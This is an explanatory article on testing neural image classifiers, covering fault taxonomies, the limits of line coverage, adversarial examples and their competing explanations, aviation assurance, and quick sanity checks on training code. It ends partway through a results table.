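# Testing a trained neural network for robustness and testing its code

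## What there is to test: data, training code, fitted model and running program

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers choose the label with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on stored numbers, from tens of thousands in a small network to billions in a large one. A training program sets these numbers by working through pictures that people have already labelled. Software testers look for differences between what a program does and what its makers require of it, and for decades they looked mainly in the code. With a neural network they also have to test the trained numbers, because these can give wrong answers even when the code has no mistakes, sometimes on a picture that looks identical to one the network gets right.

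A tester can test four things: the labelled data; the training code and the library it calls; the fitted model, which is the network with its numbers fixed after training; and the inference code, which loads those numbers and computes answers for users.

### One classifier, from data to user

A convenient example is the classifier that Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues worked on in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018). It is a residual network, a common image-processing design in which shortcuts carry data past some of the layers, and it comes from the official code of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. It classifies the colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a public collection. Every picture has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 3,072 numbers and returns one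 of ten labels.

The data comes first. People collect and label pictures, then divide them into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. A data pipeline, which is ordinary code, cleans the pictures and rescales their pixel values.

The training code then defines the network and adjusts it. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer before by its own *weights*, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear formula. The weights start out as small random values, so the first answers are useless. The *loss* is a single number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label and falls to zero when the prediction is perfect. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little.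 In one *training step*, the program takes a small batch of pictures, computes the loss and its gradient, and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient entry for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the program subtracts 0.02 from that weight. It repeats this step with further batches until the results are good enough.

The developer writes only part of the code. A library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch usually does the heavy arithmetic and calculates the gradients, and libraries have bugs too. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Fang, 2025) reports 31 new bugs, 27 of them confirmed.

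When training stops, the weights stay as they are. What remains is a mathematical function,

f(x; w) = the label for picture x, given the fixed weights w.

That function is the fitted model. It contains no rule about ears or wheels that a programmer could read and check. Whatever the network has learned about cats is spread through w.

Users reach f(x; w) only through the inference code, which often differs from the program that produced the weights. According to the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), once a model has passed on the held-back test set, engineers typically rebuild it and its data pipeline for the target platform, then have to test the rebuilt version again. They may also store each number in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 32, to save power and time. The program on a phone therefore only approximates the trained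 function, and it may give some pictures a different label.

### Fault, failure and oracle

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, though many errors never affect the service. A *fault* is the established or suspected cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one. For a classifier, a fault is a defect in the data, the code or the training choices that can cause wrong behaviour, and a failure is a wrong answer that reaches somebody.

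Under their definition, a system also fails when it meets its specification but the specification was inadequate. This matters for robustness because the written requirement for a classifier is often little more than a target score on a folder of labelled pictures. If the requirement doesn't cover slightly altered pictures, a classifier that mislabels them still meets the requirement but fails its users.

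Unlike a wrong output from most ordinary software, one wrong label from a classifier doesn't prove that the code has a bug. If the classifier's makers accept 92% accuracy, they expect it to mislabel 800 pictures out of 10,000 even when every line of code is correct. Dwarakanath and colleagues point out that a tester therefore cannot file a bug report over a single wrong label.

A tester needs a *test oracle* to judge whether an answer is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines this as a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is a line of arithmetic. For a new photograph, it is usually a person looking at the image, which is slow and expensive. An oracle for the training code is even harder to find, because nobody knows in advance which weights are right. Some mistakes in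 the code cause a crash, which serves as an oracle, but a *silent bug* is a code fault that raises no error and shows only as worse or different results.

Robustness testing easily avoids part of this problem by reusing existing labels. If the tester changes a labelled picture so slightly that a person could not see the difference, the picture still shows the same thing, so its original label can serve as the oracle for the altered version. How far the tester can change the picture before the label stops applying depends on the perturbation set, the collection of altered versions on which the model must give the same answer.

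### What the usual measurements measure

Three measurements are routine in a software project that includes a classifier, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

Unit tests run one small piece of code on an input whose correct output the tester knows. For example, a test might check that the rescaling function turns 255 into 1, or that the loss is zero for a perfect prediction. *Mock Deep Testing* (2025) uses Python's standard unit-testing tool to test the data preparation and the network definition separately. It argues that testing single components can catch crashes from bad preprocessing and some silent bugs, such as a wrong activation function (the non-linear formula inside each neuron). A passing unit test is evidence only about the piece of code it runs, on the inputs the tester chose.

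Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Conventional software makes its decisions in branches of the code, so a line that no test has run means an unchecked decision. A typical classifier network puts every picture through the same multiplications, so a single photograph of a frog can execute practically every line that computes f(x; w) and bring the reported coverage near 100%. ISTQB explains that neural networks have separate coverage measures because their behaviour does not follow explicitly coded paths.

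Held-out accuracy is the share of the test set that the fitted model labels correctly. It measures the model and estimates how often it will be right on future pictures *of the same sort*. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, distinguishes this score from the true probability of a correct answer over all future data. That probability cannot be measured directly, so the test score is used as an estimate, although test data usually fails to represent future data fully. Accuracy is also an average over isolated points, so it does not show how the model labels a picture one grey level away from a picture in the test set. It is also a poor way to detect code faults, because a bug that lowers accuracy by two percentage points leaves a figure that looks respectable to anyone who does not know the model could have scored higher.

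### Where a fault sits and where it shows

*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) classifies faults by whether they concern the data or the model, and by whether they are conceptual or in the implementation. A conceptual fault is a poor design that the code carries out faithfully. An implementation fault occurs when the code departs from the design, which may itself be sound.

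| | Conceptual fault | Implementation fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training pictures that do not resemble the ones users will send; noisy labels | A leftover experimental path in the pipeline that still runs; a loader that delivers all pictures of one class together |
| Model | An unsuitable network design or loss function | A wrongly coded gradient; two layers that share weights by accident |

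A fragile classifier produced by correct code falls in the conceptual column. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that the tests for that column assume the code has no errors. A tester who attacks a fitted model and finds it weak therefore can't tell from the attack whether a bug caused the weakness.

Zhang and colleagues make a different distinction, between the *property* under test and the *component* under test. Properties include correctness, robustness, fairness and efficiency. Components are the places where a bug may be, and they include the data, the learning program and the framework, which is their word for the library. They reasonably leave out the fitted model. Nobody writes it by hand, so unless its file is corrupted, any fault in it came from one of the components. A tester therefore measures robustness on the model but has to look for the cause of poor robustness in the components.

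Confusing the two leads to the wrong repair, such as collecting more training data when the fault is a bug in the code. Dwarakanath and colleagues list four possible reasons for a wrong output: deficient training data, a poor network design, a wrongly learnt function, or an implementation bug. They wrote in 2018 that developers almost always blamed the data and collected more.

Faults in the data and faults in the training code are easy to confuse because both affect the model only through training, which blends their effects into the same weights as everything else. In an example from Ben Braiek and Khomh, a programmer copies the routine that creates a layer and forgets to change the names of its weights, so two layers share one set. The program may not crash. Training still adjusts the weights as well as it can despite the mistake, and the resulting network is somewhat worse than it should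 be, much like one that needed more pictures. The mistake can therefore stay in the code for a long time.

One part of a calculation can also hide a fault in another. Developers often add to the loss a penalty on large weights, to stop the network from memorising its training pictures. The gradient of that penalty is simple, and when it is large it can swamp the gradient of the main loss, so a check on the total passes while the main part is wrong. Rounding can also cause failures on some machines, even when the mathematics and, in a sense, the program are right. For example, if the machine rounds a value close to zero to exactly zero and the program takes its logarithm, the result is minus infinity.

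Faults in the inference code also affect the model's answers. Suppose the phone version of a classifier rescales pictures slightly differently from the training pipeline. Users will see wrong labels on ordinary photographs and conclude that the model is fragile, but a tester who examines the original weights on a workstation will find nothing wrong with them.

### The first adversarial examples

Robustness became a subject of its own because of a failure reported in December 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could change a network's answer by altering a picture almost imperceptibly. They named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Given a picture and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel within its allowed range.

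One of their networks was small, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and it learned from 30,000 pictures of handwritten digits. On unaltered test pictures it was wrong 2% of the time. After the search had altered each test picture by an average of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it was wrong on all of them. The search was set up to continue until it succeeded, so the 100% error rate matters less than how small a change was enough. Random noise of the same size left the error at 2.2%. So the network tolerated changes of that size in nearly every direction, but failed in a few particular directions that an ordinary test would almost never hit.

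The changes were even smaller for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly, and made it label them all "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The altered digits also affected a second network trained on a different 30,000 pictures, raising its error from 2.1% to 5.9%. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the error to 43%, whereas random noise of the same size gave 2.7%. The weakness was therefore partly shared between networks with no training picture in common. The networks presumably shared training code, so this experiment alone could not exclude a common bug, but later work by other groups with other code makes that explanation very unlikely.

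A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that several standard ways of making networks generalise better, including averaging several models and switching off random neurons during training, did not significantly reduce the vulnerability. Theoretical work on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title gives its result.

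### Which object to open

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a truck correctly but calls a slightly darker copy a ship. The training set may have had no dark trucks, the pipeline may clip dark values, or the phone app may decode the file differently. The function f(x; w) may also have one of the weak directions that Szegedy and colleagues found, in which a small change to the input changes the label. The symptom is the same in each case, so the tester has to decide whether to test the data, the training code, the fitted model or the running program. ISTQB now treats input data testing and model testing as separate parts of the work, and places adversarial testing under model testing. Dwarakanath and colleagues would rule out implementation bugs first, which is sound advice if a bug is likely but slow if the model is fragile for reasons that no code review could find.

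## Why correct code can produce a fragile classifier

Code review misses this kind of fragility because the code contains no mistake to find. A training program looks for weights that make one number small, the average loss over the pictures it holds:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training picture, yᵢ is its label and N is the number of pictures. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that this average is close to the true error only if the training pictures are a good sample of the pictures the model will be given later, and that developers often cannot get such a sample. Even with a perfect sample, the average loss, like test accuracy, covers only individual pictures and not the ones close to them.

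A formula that did cover the neighbourhood of each picture would look different. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use an adversarial loss, which for a set of N pictures comes to

adversarial loss = (1/N) × Σ max over δ in Δ of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ)

where Δ is the perturbation set and δ is one allowed change. To minimise it, the program has to look for the worst allowed change to each picture before it adjusts the weights. A developer who codes the average loss correctly has a correct program, even if the users needed the adversarial loss to be small as well. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that standard training never specifies that the function should resist adversarial examples, although a network with enough neurons can represent a function that does.

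The average loss can leave much of a model undetermined, which is easiest to see in a model that is a single weighted sum. If such a model is trained on 1,000 pictures of 3,072 values each, the training scores put at most 1,000 conditions on its 3,072 weights, so the weights can change in at least 2,072 independent directions without altering any training score. Plain gradient descent never moves the weights in those directions, because every gradient is a combination of the training pictures. The random initial values in those directions therefore remain after training.

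For a weighted sum, this slack can disappear when there are more pictures than pixel values, but a deep network has far more weights. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained a large residual network on pictures of faces after shuffling the labels at random. It still fitted 99.6% of its training pictures, but it got only 0.1% of the test pictures right. With the correct labels, the same design got 100% of the training pictures and 95.8% of the test pictures right. Networks that do almost equally well on their training pictures can therefore behave very differently on other pictures.

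### A weighted sum with 3,072 inputs

Suppose a classifier tells trucks from ships in CIFAR-10 pictures. It multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "truck" and a negative one means "ship". Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. One picture of a truck scores +0.5.

That score is 0.01 times the difference between two totals, one for the 1,536 values with positive weights and one for the 1,536 values with negative weights. A score of 0.5 means that the positively weighted values are on average 0.033 higher than the negatively weighted ones, or about eight grey levels out of 255, and the model classifies the picture as a truck because of this difference.

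Now let an attacker change every value by at most epsilon, the largest change the tester allows, and set epsilon to 8/255. The attacker raises every positively weighted value by eight levels and lowers every negatively weighted one by eight. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003, but all of them push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.46 when the attacker chooses the opposite signs, and the truck becomes a ship. (In the formula above, the signs only decide whether the 0.96 goes up or down. Values already at 0 or 1 cannot move further, which shrinks the effect a little for very dark or very bright pictures.)

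Random noise of exactly the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by eight levels, most of the small contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score, one standard deviation, is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

A tester who tried a million such random patterns should expect the best of them to move the score by less than 0.1, far too little to make the network classify the truck as a ship. The aligned change moves the score √3,072 (about 55) times as much as the random one, and this factor grows with the size of the picture, reaching 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned change moves the score by epsilon × m × n. More inputs therefore increase the total effect without making the change to any one pixel easier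 to see.

Every unit test of this classifier passes. An all-black picture gives 0, as it should. A picture with a single 1 gives the weight at that position. The gradient matches a numerical estimate to many decimal places. For the altered truck, the program returns −0.46, which is the correct value of the sum.

Fitted models behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they raised or lowered every pixel by 0.25, depending on the classifier's weights, the error rate rose to 99%. Although 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range, people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost purely black and white.

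### What line coverage records

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that line coverage reveals little about a neural network. They ran 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, on ten random test inputs each. Line coverage of the Python code used for training and testing was 100% for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough to reach it.

They also used the same ten inputs to measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input. They rescaled the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 where necessary and set the threshold at 0.75.

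| Task | Line coverage | Neuron coverage, lowest and highest of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7% and 33.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 0.3% and 1.5% |
| Steering a car from camera pictures | 100% | 2.5% and 3.9% |
| Malware in PDF files | 100% | 17.3% and 19.8% |
| Malware in Android apps | 100% | 10% and 28.6% |

The left-hand figure is solid evidence that line coverage does not distinguish ten random inputs from a serious test. That evidence is weaker than it looks in one respect, because the Python lines mostly call compiled library code, which does the arithmetic. The right-hand figures need more caution. Every input gives every neuron some value, so 0.3% means that few neurons passed a threshold that Pei and colleagues chose, not that the other 99.7% were inactive.

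In one failure from the same work, a steering network correctly turned left in a road scene but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the scene. Both images go through the same code, so line coverage does not distinguish them.

### Where the fragility comes from

Researchers disagree about how well the weighted sum explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it explained most of the problem, because designers choose neurons that behave almost linearly to make networks easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were complete, a picture and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. Instead, they lay many pieces apart, and the network behaved less linearly in the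 adversarial direction than in a random one. Attacks that recompute their direction after every small step also beat attacks that take one straight step, although the extra steps would gain nothing on a truly linear model. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), proposed that the boundary between two classes tilts until it passes close to the data, along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary. The linear explanation is exact for weighted sums and incomplete for deep networks, but later theories also use the idea that many tiny changes add up.

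Ilyas and colleagues moved the cause into the data. They call any function g that turns a picture into a number a *feature*, and with labels y of +1 and −1 they define two properties:

g is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero

g is robustly useful if the average of min over δ in Δ of y × g(x + δ) is above zero

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a *non-robust feature*. It predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make it indicate the wrong label. The eight-level difference in the truck example would be a non-robust feature if real trucks tended to have it. It would then be real evidence for "truck", and a classifier trained only for accuracy would tend to use it.

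To find out whether such features exist in real data, they altered every CIFAR-10 training picture slightly, so that a standard classifier gave it a different label, and then relabeled the picture to match. To a person, the labels in the new training set looked wrong. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary pictures with the true labels. The networks got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In the second case, relying on what a person can see in the pictures would have produced wrong answers on the test, so the networks must have learned from the tiny alterations. This result is hard to explain if adversarial changes are only accidents of one network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the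 finding to medical images.

Some adversarial examples, however, are accidents of one particular network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, kept the right label. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the training on wrong labels with his altered pictures, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features explain all adversarial examples.

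Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds in ordinary attacks. They tested each successful alteration on four more networks trained in the same way. Very small alterations often exploited a blind spot of the attacked network alone, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns that the networks shared. Alterations that relied on blind spots were also easier to undo. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training were applied, the network again classified correctly about 86% of the pictures built to fool only one network, compared with 4.5% of those from the standard attack.

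In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) disputed that non-robust features are useful in general. They found that these features helped in training with labels but were of little use to methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They therefore regard the features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. If they are right, a classifier's fragility comes from the combination of the data and the training method.

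In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied how much of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network passed that level, and repeated this many times. Then they counted the directions in which the resulting pictures spread out, using the formula (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. The count is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. Real pictures of one class score about 10. For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the regions for "cat" and the other classes scored about 3,060. A region that fills nearly all the available directions passes close to almost every picture, including pictures of dogs. The attack they used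 fooled this network on every test picture.

Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most resistant. This is a correlation, and the same training may well cause both. The simplified model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, also does not fully explain the fragility. In the model, the squared distance from a random point to the region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions, but changing every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3. The distances measured in real networks did fall towards zero.

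Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, can make the network fragile. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so each feature leaks slightly into others. An attacker can change many features a little so that their leaks add up in one target feature, the same kind of sum as in the truck example but one layer further in. In small artificial networks, packing in more features generally made the models more fragile, and training on adversarial examples reduced the packing. For a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that robust training went with signs of less packing, because nobody can set the amount of superposition directly. *Why Does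 Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduced packing to robust training discarding the non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to pack.

Gradient descent itself may be partly responsible, even when it works exactly as intended. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved for a simplified setting that it pushes each neuron towards an average of several useful features where it could have kept them apart, and that this makes the network easier to fool. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied about the smallest case possible: two neurons and two training points, one at −1 and one at +1. The safest place for the boundary is 0. After training has separated the points, the boundary sits at

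(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ their added constants. The top of the fraction settles at a value that depends on the random starting weights, while the bottom grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Gradient descent does reach 0 in the limit, but to halve the remaining distance it has to square the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect large networks to be no faster, though their proof covers only this one.

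Salvatore and colleagues, as well as Gorton and Lewis, say that researchers have not agreed on an explanation for this fragility. A tester can work without one, because none of the proposed explanations involves a coding error.

### The objection that the objective is code too

A programmer could fairly reply that the training setup is also code. Someone wrote the loss function, set the number of training passes, and wrote the routine that crops and flips the images, and different code there would have produced a different model.

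Even when the code is correct, a classifier's robustness can depend on the training loss and the number of passes through the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which replaces the average loss with an equal mixture of ordinary loss and loss on adversarial examples. This cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Torp and colleagues instead wrote a training routine that rewards non-robust features, to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in the training data, and accepted that this made the model more fragile. The number of passes can matter as much as the loss. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly all-black from nearly all-white images, with 10% of the labels wrong. This task has a robust solution that tolerates changes of 0.9 per pixel. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. After 20 passes, it had also fitted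 the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

Robustness depends on the training code, and a developer who wants a more robust network will often have to edit that code. But testing the code won't necessarily reveal the problem, because a code test checks only that the program carries out its design, and choosing the average loss as the training objective is a fault in the design itself.

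Reading the code is also a poor substitute for measuring the model. Adding random noise of size epsilon to every training picture gives little protection against adversarial changes of the same size, though a reviewer who saw that line of code might expect it to. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two versions, and the error on adversarial examples was 86.2% with one and 90.4% with the other, against 89.4% without noise. Noise helps so little because it almost never points in the direction that changes the weighted sum most.

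The same code can also produce models that differ in robustness. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to filter the training pictures, so that the pictures kept mainly the features this model relied on. Ordinary training on the filtered pictures then produced a classifier with some robustness. The effect is small at the usual epsilon of 8/255, where Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% robust accuracy (the share of test pictures still classified correctly under attack), against 61.6% for adversarial training. Random starting weights also matter. Nakkiran made pictures that fooled one network but almost never fooled another with the same design, dataset and training procedure. Retraining a model therefore changes which pictures fool it, so the new model has to be tested again.

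No known choice of training code removes the need to measure robustness. The most robust of four networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared in detail reached 71.07% robust accuracy at 8/255, so the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the pictures.

### How aviation assurance treats the difference

Aviation regulators have had to address this because they rely heavily on coverage when approving aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers write requirements, derive tests from them and then measure which parts of the code those tests have run. For the most critical software, the tests must show that every condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. A gap in coverage points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for.

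None of this carries over well to a fitted model. The truck classifier's code makes only one decision, a final check of the score's sign, so two pictures satisfy the strictest coverage rule. DO-178C also expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a single weight of 0.01 serves. The program that runs the network on board is still software, so the coverage rules remain useful for it.

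The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on this problem with the company Daedalean in a project called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The project produced a first version of what EASA calls *learning assurance*, a set of checks on the learning process to go alongside those on the code. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, down from requirements to code and up again through tests. EASA's diagram is a W, with the work on data and training in the middle. An updated version appears in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers those that work in a team with people and may take decisions under their oversight.

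In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes as guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it wants a structured approach "rather than treating AI as a simple software update", with requirements that depend on how much authority a system has and how a failure would affect safety. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA is less definite about what evidence would be enough, and says that its concept papers leave several areas where further research has to find efficient and practicable ways of showing compliance.

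## Testing the training code and the libraries under it

Code tests find many mistakes quickly, though they cannot measure a fitted model's robustness. A check on a single batch of images takes seconds, while a full training run can take days. A tester who skips these checks may spend a week attacking a model that is weak only because of one wrong number in the data pipeline.

### What developers get wrong

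*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies the mistakes people make in deep learning programs. The team examined 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes about programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. These came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers share code, and 149 of them described faults specific to neural networks. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more mentions of faults. The team sorted all 375 into 92 types under five headings.

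| Heading | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's design | Too many or too few layers; an unsuitable activation function |
| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers (*tensors*) with the wrong shape, type or format | A transposed array; text where the layer needs numbers |
| Training | Data quality, preprocessing, loss function and settings; the largest group | Wrong pixel encoding; missing rescaling; wrong labels |
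| GPU usage | Work on graphics processors | A faulty transfer of data to the processor |
| API | Calls to the library | A missing or misplaced call |

Another 21 developers then answered a survey about 15 groups of faults from this scheme. For 13 of the groups, at least half of the developers had encountered such faults.

The websites and the interviews turned up quite different faults. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times online and 5 times in interviews. Too little training data came up 14 times in interviews and never online, and wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once online. Without the interviews, the scheme would have lacked 27 of its 92 types. The sources probably differ because a crash produces an error message that a stranger can explain, whereas a model that performs slightly worse than hoped is hard to diagnose on a forum. Public records of faults therefore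 overrepresent crashes relative to silent bugs.

This matters because researchers take most of their test cases from those records. They collect the cases into benchmarks, which pair faulty programs with repaired versions, to measure how well testing tools work. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined five benchmarks with 490 faults, 305 of which were suitable for the study. They checked whether the faulty code, the repair and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. They then dropped the two data conditions for faults in array shapes, where data hardly matters, and reproduced 49 of the 90 faults they tried.

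In one case, a programmer's classifier for handwritten digits was stuck at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. According to the accepted answer, the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test pictures, probably because of a typo. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's repaired version also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which nobody in the discussion had suggested. A tool that flagged the activation functions would therefore be counted as correct, even though they were not a fault.

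### Six checks to run before training

Experienced developers have long shared quick checks by word of mouth. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 of them in a PyTorch library that runs them all on one batch and then restores the model's earlier state. Six of these checks cover most of what a tester of the CIFAR-10 classifier needs.

The quickest check sends one batch through the network and compares the output's shape with the expected one. A batch of 64 pictures enters as 64 × 3 × 32 × 32 numbers and should come out as 64 × 10 scores, one for each class. Most shape mistakes crash the program at this point, but some don't. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a program that loaded its data with the dimensions in the wrong order: "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did". Libraries also stretch arrays of different shapes to fit each other, which is called broadcasting.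 If a program holds 100 predictions as a column and 100 labels as a row, comparing them gives 10,000 results instead of 100. With ten equally common classes, exactly 10% of those comparisons match, however good the model is.

Next comes the starting loss. Before training, a ten-class network should give each class a probability of about 1/10. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it should start near

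−ln(1/10) = ln 10 ≈ 2.303

A much higher starting loss means that the initial weights make the network confident for no reason. If it gives 98% to one arbitrary class and splits the rest evenly, the average loss is about 5.5. A much lower starting loss suggests that the labels have leaked into the input. The check is only a hint, because Gwardys found that two widely used image networks, EfficientNet and MNASNet, start at two to six times the expected loss with ten classes, and a network that ignores its input can start at exactly 2.303.

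Developers sometimes write the gradient calculation themselves instead of leaving it to the library, for speed or for an unusual operation, and a mistake in it raises no error. The gradient check compares the program's answer for a weight w with an estimate that needs only the loss L and a small number h:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

For L(w) = (3w − 1)² at w = 1, the correct gradient is 2 × (3w − 1) × 3 = 12. With h = 0.001, the losses at w + h and w − h are 4.012009 and 3.988009, so the estimate is 0.024 / 0.002 = 12. A developer who forgot the last factor of 3 would get 4, and the check would fail. This mistake would be hard to notice in training, because 4 has the same sign as 12 and the weight still moves in the right direction, only a third as far. A very small h can make the estimate less accurate. With h at one millionth, the two losses differ by only 0.000024, and ordinary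 32-bit numbers near 4 are up to 0.0000005 apart, so rounding alone can change the estimate by a per cent or more. The version in torchtest2 uses 64-bit numbers for this reason.

The fourth check trains the network on one batch repeatedly. A network with enough weights should be able to memorise 64 pictures, so if the loss does not fall, something is broken. By default, torchtest2 requires the loss to drop to a tenth of its starting value within 200 steps. This detects a learning rate of zero, a loss with no connection to the weights, and gradients that turn into "not a number" after a few steps. It misses any fault that still allows the network to memorise the batch, which can happen even when half of every picture never reaches the network.

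Another check takes a single training step and then looks for weights that have not changed. A common cause is replacing the last layer of a downloaded, trained network *after* creating the optimiser, the routine that changes the weights. The optimiser still holds the old layer's weights, so the new layer keeps its random values throughout training. The other layers adapt to these values, so the loss still falls. An unchanged weight can also be harmless. Some designs set one layer to zeros at the start of training, which blocks the gradient for the weights before it in the first step. For this reason, torchtest2 gives only a warning when a weight's gradient is exactly zero.

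Finally, the answer for one picture should not depend on the other pictures in the batch. To test this, torchtest2 replaces the first picture with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the others stay the same. The check found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the timm collection. The network cuts each picture into windows and is meant to compare every window with a summary of its own picture. The code arranged the windows picture by picture but repeated the summaries in turn (first, second, first, second), so it matched windows from one picture with the summary of another. The class scores, whose average size was 0.21, changed by up to 0.01 depending on which pictures were in the batch. Changing one function call fixed the bug. In a robustness test, a fault like this could let an altered picture fool the model in one batch but not in another.

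### How many faults the checks find

Gwardys tested the checks by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in healthy models. A detection counted only if the tool failed the altered model and passed the original. The results for some of the bugs on 103 models used during development were as follows.

| Planted bug | torchtest2 reports a failure | torchtest2 reports a failure or a new warning | Overfitting one batch |
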